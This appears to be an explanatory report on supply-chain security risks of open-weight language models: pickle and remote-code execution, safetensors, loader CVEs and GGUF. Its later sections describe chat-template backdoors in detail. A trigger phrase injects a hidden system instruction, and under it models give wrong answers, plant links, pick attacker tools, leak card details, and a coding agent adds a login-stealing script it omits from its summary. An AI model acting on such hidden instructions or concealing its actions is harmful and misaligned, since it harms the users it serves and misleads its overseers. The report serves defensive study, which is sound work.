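# Security risks of community contributions and plugins for open-weight language models

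## What outsiders can add to an open-weight model

An open-weight language model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers that training produces, usually several billion of them. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and the DeepSeek models are well-known families. People share these models on model hubs, websites that are roughly like GitHub for models. Hugging Face, the largest hub, hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026). ModelScope and OpenCSG are smaller hubs.

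In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined the most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, including image and speech models. They found that companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the years up to 2022 to 37% in 2025, by which time individual users and volunteer communities together had 48%. Some of these users and communities train their own models, and many publish a changed copy of someone else's model, an adapter that alters it, or a plugin that lets it do something new. Some of these contributions run as programs on the downloader's computer, while others contain no harmful program but can still change what the model writes or does.

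### The files in a repository

A repository is the folder where a hub keeps one published model. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (Wu, 2026) lists the typical files: a README, several small configuration and tokenizer files, the weights split into numbered files, and sometimes Python files. Hugging Face's tiny test repository *remote_code_model_with_dots_v1.0* contains most of these. It totals 25.6 MB, including a 757-byte configuration, a 2.51 kB chat template and a 334-byte Python module.

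| Part | Who usually writes it | Code, instructions or data |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The original developer, or the contributor who changed them | Data, in formats that hold only numbers; some older formats can run code on opening |
| Configuration | The original developer | Data, though it can point to Python files |
| Tokenizer | The original developer | Data: the rules for cutting text into the units a model processes |
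| Chat template | The original developer, sometimes an outside volunteer | A small program, whose output the model reads as part of its instructions |
| Python files | Whoever designed the model's architecture | Code, which runs on the user's machine if the user allows it |
| Model card (the README) | Whoever publishes the repository | Text for people, with some data for the hub's search |

A model needs code as well as weights, to specify which numbers to multiply together. For common designs, that code is already on the user's machine. In Wu's example, the configuration of a Llama-type model gives the type, the number of layers (32) and the length of the internal vectors (4,096 numbers). `transformers`, Hugging Face's Python library for loading models, then uses its built-in code for that type. A new design has no built-in code, so its repository includes Python files, and the user sets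 `trust_remote_code=True` (the remote-code flag) to make the library download and run them.

Siddiq and colleagues explain that a team that invents a new attention mechanism or a new way of encoding word order must publish its code along with the weights, because users would otherwise have to rebuild the design by hand. DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open-weight models, includes a file of such code. Requiring the flag is therefore not suspicious in itself, and users get into the habit of setting it.

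A language model receives a conversation as one continuous run of text, with no built-in way to tell who is speaking. The chat template produces that text by looping over the messages, putting a marker for the speaker's role before each, and joining everything together. It looks like a formatting file, but it is written in Jinja, which Hugging Face's *Writing a chat template* says allows Python-like code. Templates for models that use tools can exceed 100 lines. Someone who does not own the model can also propose a template by opening a pull request (a suggested change that the owner may accept). Hugging Face encourages this where the existing template is missing or wrong. Its *Chat Templates* says that a format that differs from the one used in training usually causes "severe, silent performance degradation".

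### Copies, adapters and merged models

Hugging Face's *Model Cards* lists four ways one model can derive from another. One is fine-tuning, in which a contributor continues training the model on new examples, such as legal texts or a language the original handled badly, and publishes the changed weights. Companies, universities and hobbyists all publish fine-tuned models.

A quantised copy is the same model with its numbers stored at lower precision. An eight-billion-parameter model takes about 16 GB at 16 bits per number, which calls for a specialised graphics card, but only about 4 GB at 4 bits, which fits on a laptop. The usual format is GGUF, a single file that holds the weights, settings and chat template. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Hugging Face had over 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories,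 and that GGUF made up 89.5% of the quantised models there. The chat template is a small program, so whoever makes the copy distributes code as well as weights, even though the conversion seems mechanical.

An adapter is much smaller. Most contributors make one with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a correction. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices that the contributor has trained. If *W* is 4,096 × 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-16 correction needs 131,072, under 1% of that. Individuals can afford to train adapters and share them in bulk. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that most generative models on Hugging Face rely on adapters, although the examples behind that finding are mainly image generators.

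Merging combines the weights of two or more existing models, in the simplest case by averaging them. It needs little or no further training, and *Model Merging* (2026) notes that people can do it on consumer-grade hardware. The paper also reports that merges made up roughly 30% of the models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's ranking of open models. However, Longpre and colleagues attribute only 1.3% of 2025 downloads to merged models, compared with 12.2% to quantised ones. The two samples differ, but merging seems to be more popular with publishers than with users.

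All four kinds of contribution are data, apart from the template and any accompanying Python files. Contributions can also build on one another. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced the family tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 and found 146 derivatives over five generations. Eighteen were made directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and thirteen by quantisation, and only two of these, both fine-tuned, had derivatives themselves. A user of a model far down such a tree depends on every publisher above it. Documentation also gets worse down the tree. A derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Fewer than 30% of the models on the hub name a parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the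 World's Models*.

### Plugins

A plugin is any outside component that gives a model new abilities. The simplest is a tool, a function such as "search the web" or "read this file" that the surrounding software runs when the model outputs a call to it. An agent is software that lets a model carry out a task in many steps, calling tools as it goes.

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to connect models to such tools. It has since become the de facto standard for connecting agents to business software, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. An MCP server is a program that offers tools, and often documents and ready-made prompts, through this protocol. Companies write servers for their own products, and volunteers write many others. The server runs on the user's machine or someone else's, and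 the model reads the descriptions and results it returns. The MCP specification warns that the protocol works through "arbitrary data access and code execution paths".

A skill is a folder of written instructions for an agent to follow, often with scripts for the machine to run. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a file named `SKILL.md`, with a name, a description and unrestricted free text. The agent loads the name and description of every installed skill when it starts. It loads the full text when it judges that a task calls for the skill, and opens the scripts and reference files only when it needs them. An optional, experimental field lists tools that the skill may use with prior approval, and the specification's example covers all commands of Git, the version-control program. Anyone can publish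 a skill on a plugin registry such as ClawHub.

### Why projects want outside work

The most obvious reason outsiders add to a model is that its original developers leave work undone. Developers typically release full-precision weights and, as Fogel and colleagues observe, rely on community members to make the GGUF files that people run. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, accounted for over 22% of recent downloads in Longpre and colleagues' data. Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* does advise developers to consider publishing quantised versions themselves and to regularly review changes that other users propose.

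Colin Raffel, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that a wide community should keep improving shared models, as volunteers do with open-source software. He made the case in a December 2021 blog post, *A Call to Build Models Like We Build Open-Source Software*, and again in *Building Machine Learning Models Like Open Source Software* (2023). He complained that developers release a model and then never update it. He points out that Python would lack Unicode support and thousands of bug fixes from volunteers if it had stayed at its first release. He wanted contributors to have small patches, methods for merging conflicting changes, automatic tests, and version numbers that would tell users whether an update might break their work. Raffel and Kandpal later presented git-theta, a version-control tool for this purpose.

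Model hubs have a community of contributors, as open-source software does, but much less of the review in which a maintainer examines a change before it enters the version everyone uses. A contributor can publish a separate copy of a model on a hub without anyone's approval.

Raffel also explained why a maintainer would struggle to review changes to a model. A patch to a program might change one comparison in one line, and a competent reader can work out its effects. Ordinary training adjusts every parameter at every step, so two versions of an eight-billion-parameter model can differ by eight billion small changes. A reader can't look up what any single parameter means, because the model's behaviour depends on all of them together. An adapter changes fewer numbers but is no easier to read. Rounding alone makes a quantised copy differ from the original almost everywhere. A suspicious user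 could repeat the conversion with the same software and settings and compare the results, but that takes almost as much work as making the copy themselves. Chat templates are easier to review. Fogel and colleagues found 3,130 distinct ones among the GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, few enough for a patient team to read in full.

Reviewers can check weights only by running the model and looking at its answers. Software projects have public tests that a change must pass, but people judge a general-purpose model on dozens of tasks, and Raffel notes that retraining and testing it on each of them for every proposed change could be too expensive. Tests also cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, so a model can pass them all and still contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger such as a phrase.

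### Three risks

Contributions can do harm in three ways, and a defence against one of them may do nothing about another.

Malicious code is a program, hidden in a repository or plugin, that attacks the user's machine when it runs. It might steal passwords or open a connection that lets the attacker send commands to the machine. The attack doesn't depend on the quality of the model's answers and can succeed before the model produces any output.

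An attacker can deliberately alter a model's behaviour through its weights, an adapter, a chat template or the text of a skill, even when every program involved works as its makers intended. This is harder to distinguish from malicious code when the model is part of an agent, because an altered model can issue a harmful command. The cause is still the altered behaviour, and because the command appears in none of the files, a search for malicious programs would find nothing.

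Unintended functionality consists of flaws that contributors introduce by accident, though an outsider may later exploit them. Siddiq and colleagues give examples from contributors with little security training, such as unsafe start-up code, passwords left in a file, and calls to insecure software packages. Other examples are a skill with permission to run more commands than its task requires, a wrong chat template that makes a model worse without obvious signs, and a fine-tuned copy that has lost an ability its maker did not test. Checking a publisher's identity does not protect against these flaws, because the publisher is honest.

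### A running example

Suppose a developer wants a coding assistant that runs on her own laptop, so that her employer's source code never leaves it. The company behind a well-known model has released only a full-precision version, which is too large for her laptop's memory. She instead downloads a quantised GGUF copy from the hub, which has a high download count but comes from an account she does not recognise. She adds an adapter from another stranger, advertised as improving answers about the programming language her team uses. Then she installs a skill that tidies her changes and submits them with Git. The skill is pre-approved to run any Git command.

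She now relies on the company that trained the model, as she would have anyway. She also relies on the stranger who quantised it for everything in the file, including the chat template, and if that template came from a volunteer's pull request, she relies on the volunteer too. She relies on the people who wrote the conversion software and the program that runs the model, on the adapter's author, and on whoever supplied the adapter's training examples. The adapter's author probably tested it on the full-precision model, and possibly nobody has tried it on this quantised copy. The skill's author wrote the instructions her agent will follow and the scripts it can run, and those scripts may pull in packages by people neither she nor the skill's author has heard of. The section "How platforms and developers vet contributions" covers how she could check any of this.

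She also relies on the operators of the hub and the registry to deliver the files unchanged. Siddiq and colleagues describe two ways this can fail even when the authors are honest. An attacker can take over a respected contributor's account, or tamper with a mirror or a stored copy while the original repository stays clean. The download count that reassured her records how many times people fetched the file, not whether anyone inspected it. The model's page names the well-known model as its parent based on metadata that the uploader can fill in.

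## What file formats and loading software permit

A program has to load a model's files before the model can run. What a malicious file can do during loading depends on its format and on the program. The format specifications and most of the source code are public, so researchers don't have to wait for an attack to work out whether a file could make the loader run a command.

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. PyTorch, the main library for building and training models, uses it by default to save models, according to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics*. The saved file, usually ending in `.pt` or `.pth`, is a ZIP archive. It normally holds the weights as plain blocks of numbers, and a small pickle file, `data.pkl`, contains instructions for reassembling them.

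These directions are a list of instructions for a simple machine inside Python, which *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the Pickle Machine. It works on a stack, a pile of values where each instruction adds to the top or removes from it. Many instructions only make ordinary values such as numbers and lists, but a few import a Python function by name and call it.

The official documentation page, Python's *pickle*, gives a harmless example, a handwritten file that makes the computer print "hello world". It has six instructions:

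1. Import the function `system` from Python's `os` module and put it on the stack. This function passes a line of text to the operating system as a command.
2. Put a marker on the stack to show where the function's arguments begin.
3. Put the text `echo hello world` on the stack.
4. Gather everything above the marker into one package of arguments.
5. Take the function and its arguments off the stack, call the function, and put the result back.
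6. Stop, and return whatever is on top of the stack to the program that opened the file.

The computer prints the greeting at step 5, but the program that opened the file gets its object only after step 6. Here the object is the number 0, which means that the command succeeded. Checking the loaded object would therefore come too late to stop the command. The check might also find nothing wrong, because a pickle file can call a function and then build a good model.

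The example file contains no program code of its own because pickle saves functions by name only. The loader looks up each name among the modules on the user's machine. `os.system` comes with Python, so an attacker has to supply only its name and a shell command.

Pickle allows function calls during loading because some objects can't be rebuilt from saved values alone. An object that reads from a text file, for example, has to reopen that file when Python loads it. A class can define a method, `__reduce__`, that returns a function and its arguments, and Python records both for use at loading time. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a tensor (a block of weights) whose method returns a function for reading the weights from disk. The Pickle Machine calls that function the same way it would call `os.system`, which runs shell commands.

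Python's documentation advises users to "only unpickle data you trust", and Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about pickle back to 2011. In March 2025, they still found pickle files in about 44.9% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. Many of these repositories also have the same weights in a safer format and keep the pickle for older software. In those cases, the user's loader determines which copy it opens.

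Inspecting a suspicious pickle file can be risky, because the command `python -m pickle` runs the file's instructions to display its contents. The separate tool `pickletools` lists the instructions without running them.

### Configuration files and the remote-code flag

A model's configuration is normally stored in JSON, a text format for names and values that has no way to call a function. According to Python's documentation, reading untrusted JSON does not by itself let code run. The danger comes from how the loading software uses the values.

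In `transformers`, the entry to look for is `auto_map`, which matches the library's general-purpose loaders with Python classes in the repository. In DeepSeek-R1's configuration, for example, it matches `AutoConfig` with `configuration_deepseek.DeepseekV3Config`, which refers to the class `DeepseekV3Config` in the file `configuration_deepseek.py`. Other entries do the same for the model itself. An entry can also begin with the name of another repository, in which case the code comes from that repository instead of the one the user looked at.

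If the user has set the remote-code flag, the library downloads the Python file, imports it and creates the class. Importing a Python file runs every statement at its top level, so malicious code there can run before the library uses the class. If the flag is off and the library has no built-in code for the model, loading stops until the user gives permission.

Siddiq and colleagues point out that the flag gives the repository's code the same privileges as any other Python program the user starts. In the running example, that code could read the employer's source code and send it over the network. PyTorch Hub, a smaller collection of models, has a similar setting, `trust_repo`.

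The files in `auto_map` can import others, which makes it harder to see what will run. Siddiq and colleagues collected 128,487 Python files from about 45,000 repositories with custom code on five hubs. They traced imports and function calls from the files that loaders open first and found that 67,009 files could run during loading. The average is about one and a half files per repository, so a user could often read all of them before loading the model. The tracing may have missed some files, because Python programs can choose what to import while running.

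The permission to run a repository's Python files covers whatever is in the repository on the day of the download. A user who has read the code can set the library to load that exact revision, meaning one saved state of the repository. Otherwise she may later run different code, put there by the owner or by someone who has taken over the owner's account. Choosing a repository with a safe weight format does not remove this risk, because the Python files run regardless of the weight format.

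A configuration file might also do harm in a repository with no Python files, by pointing trusted code at an untrusted file. *A Rusty Link in the AI Supply Chain* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of `retrieval_rag.py`, a file in `transformers` itself that contains code to open pickle files. An attacker could write a configuration that directs this code to a malicious pickle.

Ding and colleagues group dangerous entries by what the loading software does with them:

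- **File operations.** The software opens or writes a file, which could expose private information on the user's machine or load something harmful.
- **Website operations.** The software contacts a website. This reveals the user's internet address and may download another file that runs.
- **Repository operations.** The software fetches material from another repository, which could supply a poisoned model or a malicious script.

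They then searched the configuration files of 150,000 Hugging Face repositories, using simple rules to find words such as "url" or "file" in entry names, and web addresses or file paths in the values. The search flagged 13,091 repositories for file operations, 1,324 for website operations and 35,761 for repository operations.

The last figure, almost a quarter of the sample, is weak evidence of attacks. The rule behind it flags a configuration whose `_name_or_path` entry differs from the repository's name. `transformers` has commonly filled that entry with the name or folder of the model the contributor started from, so the rule can easily flag a legitimate fine-tuned copy.

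Ding and colleagues' follow-up supports this reading. They built ConfigScan, a tool in which a language model reads the configuration together with the README and related code, and ran it on 1,000 of the flagged repositories. After checking the results by hand, they judged 998 harmless. The other two, both named RagRetriever, referred to unknown repositories. The paper describes these references as potential risks but reports no malware behind them. One belongs to an account named HuggingWorm, which sounds more like a researcher's demonstration than an attempt to deceive.

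### Safetensors

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a replacement for pickle. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header, according to the loader's source code on docs.rs. The header is JSON text that lists each tensor's name, number type, shape, and start and end byte positions. Everything after the header is numbers. The format has no instruction for importing or calling a function.

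The loader also rejects any header that isn't valid JSON. According to a more recent version of the source on docs.rs, it rejects headers longer than 100,000,000 bytes, which limits how much work a malicious header can create. The format description on docs.rs requires the listed tensors to cover the whole data area.

Suppose a file has an 80-byte header and one tensor of six numbers at two bytes each. Its length must be 8 + 80 + 12 = 100 bytes. If someone adds a single byte at the end, the loader rejects the file. This rule is meant to prevent polyglot files, which are valid in two formats at once. Without it, one program could read a file as a model while another reads it as an archive of executable programs.

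Kellas and colleagues call the safetensors format secure, citing independent security audits. It became a PyTorch Foundation project in April 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Announces Safetensors as Newest Contributed Project* (2026). In that announcement, Luc Georges and Lysandre Debut of Hugging Face described the move as a step towards using a safe format everywhere by default.

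Safetensors protects users only when they load the safetensors file itself. The same repository can also contain a pickle copy of the weights, or Python files that require the remote-code flag. The weights in a safetensors file can also contain a backdoor, because the format's checks cover the number and placement of the values but cannot cover their effect on the model's behavior.

### Weights-only loading

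For the pickle files that remain in use, PyTorch offers a restricted version of the Pickle Machine. Python's documentation describes the general method. Whenever a pickle file names a function, Python calls `find_class` to look it up, and a programmer can replace `find_class` with a version that accepts only names on a list. The documentation's example permits five harmless types, such as ranges and sets. With that list, the "hello world" file fails at its first instruction.

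PyTorch's setting `weights_only=True` works the same way. Its list covers what the loader needs to rebuild tensors, plus a few simple types. The loader's source file, *weights only unpickler*, includes ordered dictionaries and counters among these types. The loader cannot import anything new while reading a model file. Since version 2.6, `torch.load` has used this setting unless the calling program turns it off or supplies its own pickle module.

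If a file needs a function that isn't on the list, loading fails with an error message that suggests either adding the function to the list or turning off the restriction, which lets the file call anything. PyTorch recommends doing either only for a file from a trusted source. Its function `get_unsafe_globals_in_checkpoint` finds names that aren't on the list without running the file, but it can miss types that the file builds during loading. Someone who can't edit the program that calls `torch.load` can impose the restriction by setting the environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD=1`.

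The main practical difficulty is that legitimate models sometimes need functions that PyTorch's default list does not permit. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle models. In 219 of those examined (15.4%), at least one model used a function that was not on the list. Many of the missing functions came from widely used libraries such as NumPy and `transformers`.

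One model outside the default list is `ner-english-fast`, which finds names of people and places in English text and has had over a million downloads. The model is harmless, but the developers of flair, the library that loads it, turned off weights-only loading so that models like this would work. A flair user may therefore never see the error message. Kellas and colleagues propose a separate list for each library (see "Tests of scanners and restricted loaders").

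The developer in the running example could run into this problem with her adapter. Current tools usually save adapters as safetensors, but an older one may be a pickle file. To use it with her GGUF copy, she would probably have to convert it, and the conversion program would have to open the pickle.

PyTorch's documentation lists several limits of weights-only loading. It doesn't stop a file from exhausting the machine's memory or processor time. A malformed file might also corrupt memory, though PyTorch's developers try to prevent this. A file might also contain a harmless-looking list of positions that later causes the user's own program to write outside the memory it should be using.

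### Flaws in the safe settings

PyTorch does not consider it a flaw that an unrestricted pickle file can run code. Its security policy, *SECURITY.md*, states that "Pytorch models are programs" and equates running an untrusted model with running untrusted code. The more serious cases are those in which a file could run code even though the user had chosen a protective setting. The table lists the main ones by CVE number, the standard identifier for a publicly recorded software flaw, and adds an older flaw in the handling of chat templates.

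| Software | Flaw | Protection involved | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | CVE-2025-32434 | Weights-only loading | 2.5.1 and earlier | 2.6.0 |
| PyTorch | CVE-2026-24747 | Weights-only loading | Before 2.10.0 | 2.10.0 |
| vLLM | CVE-2025-66448 | Remote-code flag left off | Before 0.11.1 | 0.11.1 |
| vLLM | CVE-2026-22807 | Remote-code flag left off | From 0.10.1, before 0.14.0 | 0.14.0 |
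| Keras | CVE-2025-1550 | Safe mode | 3.0.0 to 3.8.0 | 3.9.0 |
| Keras | CVE-2025-8747 | Safe mode | 3.0.0 to 3.10.0 | 3.11.0 |
| llama-cpp-python | CVE-2024-34359 | None; templates had full access to Python | 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 | 0.2.72 |

The earlier PyTorch flaw let a file run commands even with `weights_only=True`. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10. The researcher who reported it noted in OSV's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* that PyTorch's documentation had treated the setting as safe and that people used it for that reason. PyTorch made the setting its default in the same version that fixed the flaw, so the flaw affected users of earlier versions who had turned the setting on themselves as a precaution.

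The later PyTorch flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) made public in January 2026, let a malicious file corrupt memory and possibly run code without calling a forbidden function. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1856* (2026), the loader accepted instructions for filling in a dictionary even when the object on the stack was something else, and it didn't check that the stated size of a block of numbers matched the data in the archive. A list of permitted functions doesn't prevent this, because the file can do the damage with instructions that every pickle loader has to support.

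A fix also takes time to reach users. Debian's tracking page for this flaw, *CVE-2026-24747*, lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of the Debian operating system as vulnerable. One of those packages is version 2.6.0, which fixes the 2025 flaw but not this one.

vLLM, a program that many companies use to run models on servers, had a built-in configuration class that ran the Python files named in `auto_map` entries without checking whether the user had turned on the remote-code flag. An entry could name a second repository, so the one the user had chosen might contain no suspicious code. Version 0.11.1 fixed that class, but a separate part of vLLM had a similar fault until version 0.14.0.

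Keras, another library for building models, has a format whose configuration can name Python functions for the loader to use. Keras's safe mode is supposed to block dangerous functions, but a crafted configuration could bypass it. Version 3.9.0 fixed this flaw, but researchers then found another bypass, which remained until 3.11.0. Keras and the earlier PyTorch flaw show how hard it is to make a flexible format safe by screening the functions a file names. Safetensors avoids the problem because its format has no way to specify a function to run.

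The 2024 flaw was in how llama-cpp-python, a Python package for running GGUF models, rendered the models' chat templates. It used the ordinary version of Jinja, which lets a template reach Python's own functions, so a malicious template could run commands on the user's machine. Version 0.2.72 of the package switched to a restricted version of Jinja that blocks this access.

Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that C++ programs render templates in a restricted engine that does not use Python. The same attack therefore does not work there. A template can still change a model's behaviour without escaping from the engine, which is the subject of the next section.

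### GGUF and the bytes after the last tensor

GGUF is closer to safetensors than to pickle because it stores weights as plain numbers. A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of settings, which includes the chat template. A table of each tensor's position follows, then padding, then the weights.

GGUF and safetensors loaders differ in how they treat data that doesn't belong to any tensor. Düzgün reports that llama.cpp and LM Studio, two popular programs for running GGUF models, read only the parts of the file that the header points to. Someone can therefore add an entire program after the last tensor, and the model will load and answer as before, with no warning. The safetensors loader rejects a file if the same bytes are added to it. Pickle's loader, like the GGUF programs, ignores any bytes after the end of the saved object, according to Python's documentation.

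A user can check for such an addition by comparing the file's length with the point where the model's data should end, which is the start of the weights section plus the end position of the farthest tensor within it. If the weights section starts at byte 6,000,000 and its farthest tensor ends 4,000,000,000 bytes later, the file should be 4,006,000,000 bytes long, apart from perhaps a little padding. If the file is a megabyte longer, it contains something the model doesn't use.

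The extra bytes can't run unless another program, or a command the user types, extracts and starts them. The space after the last tensor can therefore hide malware, but it isn't the same kind of flaw as those in PyTorch or vLLM. Düzgün, who promotes a tool for detecting these files, reports finding malware hidden this way on Hugging Face (see "Reports of actual attacks"). His description of the loaders doesn't depend on those findings, and anyone can check it against llama.cpp's public source code.

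Specifications and advisories of this kind can show that an attack is possible, but not how common it is. A severity score of 9.3 reflects how easily an attacker could use a flaw and how much damage could follow, whether or not anyone has used it. The closest figure here to a frequency is Ding and colleagues' two cases in 1,000, but it comes from repositories their rules had already flagged, so it isn't a rate for Hugging Face as a whole.

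## Experiments with altered chat templates

The fix for CVE-2024-34359 stopped chat templates from running commands through llama-cpp-python, but a template still produces the model's input text. Someone who redistributes a GGUF copy can therefore change how the model answers by editing a few lines of its template, without changing the weights.

Fogel and colleagues built such templates, measured their effect, and published the code and raw results. Two of the four authors work at Pillar Security, a company that sells detection of malicious model files, and the other two work at Fujitsu Research of Europe.

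### How a template hides an instruction

The altered template contains a trigger phrase, τ, and a hidden instruction, π. Let *m* be a conversation and *T*(*m*) the text that the original template makes from it. The altered template, *T*′, then works as follows:

- *T*′(*m*) = π followed by *T*(*m*), if the user's latest message contains τ
- *T*′(*m*) = *T*(*m*), otherwise

When the trigger is absent, the model receives exactly the text that the original template would have produced, so testing without the trigger can't reveal the change. The addition takes fewer than ten lines, in a template that may have hundreds.

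Suppose the GGUF copy in the running example had such a template, with the trigger "make it production ready". The developer could use her assistant for weeks and see nothing wrong. When she typed that phrase, the template would add an instruction to insert a stranger's script into any web page the model writes. She wouldn't see the instruction, because her chat window shows only her message and the reply.

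The model gives the hidden text high priority because of where the template puts it. An application's operator normally writes the system messages, and model developers train their models to treat these messages as authoritative. An altered template can label its own text as a system message and place it ahead of the operator's. Filters that check the user's messages for attacks don't catch this text because they run before the template adds it.

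### Wrong answers and planted links

Fogel and colleagues tested eighteen models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They ran each model with the original and the altered template, both with and without the trigger. Testing the trigger with the original template matters because a phrase such as "please answer precisely", the trigger in the first test, might affect the answers by itself.

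In that test, each model answered 500 factual questions per condition, and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers. Mean accuracy fell from 89.6% with the original template and no trigger to 14.8% with the altered template and the trigger. In the other two conditions, accuracy differed from the baseline by 1.7 percentage points on average. Many of the errors were hard to spot. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model changed its answer from "the priesthood", which was correct, to becoming a doctor. Other errors were more obvious, such as naming Sydney as the capital of Australia.

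The second test used the trigger "include references if relevant" and an instruction to add the attacker's link. The link was visible in the answer, hidden in an HTML comment that a browser doesn't display, or encoded in Base64, which makes it look like random characters. The attack success rate, meaning the share of trials in which the attacker achieved their aim, averaged about 90% for visible links, 81% for links in HTML comments and 67% for Base64 links. No model produced the link in the other three conditions.

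| Model | Accuracy, original template, no trigger | Accuracy, altered template, trigger | Visible link | Link in comment | Encoded link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.8% | 19.2% | 39% | 70% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 7.2% | 85% | 60% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.0% | 67.6% | 100% | 65% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 75.8% | 4.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
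| Mean of all eighteen | 89.6% | 14.8% | 90% | 81% | 67% |

The paper's abstract gives success rates "exceeding 80%" for the links. That is true of the first two forms and of the average over all the prompts (about 82%), but not of the encoded form. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026), on Pillar's website, raises the figure to "exceeding 90%", which at best describes only the visible link.

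The paper reports testing the encoded link with 100 prompts per model, yet all eighteen success rates are multiples of 20%. For the link in a comment, tested with 200 prompts, they are all multiples of 5%. Separate prompts should also have produced figures such as 63% or 78%. Perhaps many prompts were near-duplicates, or the scoring grouped them. Either way, the paper's confidence intervals for these two forms are probably too narrow. The accuracy results don't show this pattern.

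Larger models were often easier to exploit. Among the Llama models, the success rate for the visible link rose with size, from 39% at one billion parameters through 64% and 85% to 100% at 70 billion. Fogel and colleagues suggest that models that follow instructions better also follow hidden ones more reliably, though they acknowledge that they haven't shown a causal link. Fourteen of the eighteen models have nine billion parameters or fewer, so the evidence on large models is limited and the results are more relevant to laptop users like the developer in the running example.

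The program used to run the model made little difference. The researchers repeated the tests with three of the models on llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang, and accuracy with the trigger present stayed below 10% on all four. The success rate for links varied more, from 54.5% to 67% for Llama 3.1 8B. All four programs render the template before the model runs, so switching between them does not protect against the attack.

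### Tests on agents

An agent can act on a hidden instruction immediately, whereas a wrong answer does harm only if someone relies on it. Fogel and colleagues ran 3,868 episodes, each a single run of an agent on a task, using two standard test suites for agents, AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. AgentDojo covers banking, office work, Slack messages and travel booking. In Agent Security Bench, the agent has legitimate tools and one that belongs to the attacker, and the hidden instruction was to prefer the attacker's tool.

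| Model | AgentDojo, trigger | Agent Security Bench, altered template, no trigger | Agent Security Bench, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8B | 60.9% | 3.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 68.9% | 15.0% | 33.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2% | 7.0% | 15.8% |

The percentages are attack success rates. On AgentDojo, the rate without the trigger never exceeded 0.8%. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS 20B chose the attacker's tool 17.2% of the time even with the original template, so the backdoor accounts for only about half of its rate with the trigger.

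Qwen3 8B writes out a chain of reasoning before it acts. In about 46% of the failed AgentDojo attacks on the model, this reasoning covered only the user's task and not the hidden instruction. In another 28%, the model reached its length limit before calling a tool, and in 15% it got the attacker's account number wrong. The researchers therefore attribute the low attack success rate to the way the model works and don't count it as a safety property. The comparison with the other two models is also uneven, because their hidden instructions included ready-made details for the tool call and Qwen3 8B's did not. The researchers expect that the same help would close much of the gap, but they don't report testing this.

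The attack also made the agents worse at their assigned tasks. Mistral 8B completed 35.0% of its AgentDojo tasks under normal conditions and 15.7% under attack. A user might notice the drop but would have little reason to suspect sabotage, since the agent normally fails about two tasks in three.

None of the suites' defences solved the problem. AgentDojo's defence, which marks off text from outside sources so that the model can treat it as data, made no measurable difference. Two defences in Agent Security Bench barely changed Mistral 8B's rate of 83.0%. A third, which warns the model against following other instructions, cut the rate to 36.2%, but the agent then completed none of its normal tasks. These defences are designed to stop instructions hidden in emails, web pages and tool descriptions, and a template's instruction doesn't arrive through any of those.

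The paper's two most alarming demonstrations used very few trials. In one, a shopping agent running Qwen3 14B bought goods from a mock shop with invented card details. In all four triggered trials, it sent the card details to the researchers' server and still completed the purchase. In the other, the coding agent OpenHands, running a 14-billion-parameter model, built a web application. When the user asked for the application to be made production-ready, the agent added a script that could steal visitors' login data and did not mention the script in its summary. The researchers ran that test five times with the trigger and five times without. By the statistical method used elsewhere in the paper, four successes in four trials are compatible with a true rate as low as 51%. The demonstrations show that the attack can work from start to finish in real agent software, but they give only a rough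 idea of how reliably it does so.

### BadTemplate

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, tested a simpler design in *BadTemplate*. They put the same hidden instruction into the system message of every conversation and relied on the model to detect the trigger. The models had to sort texts into categories, for example film reviews into positive and negative. The instruction was to choose the attacker's category whenever a text contained the meaningless word "cf" or, in another version, the sentence "I watched this movie".

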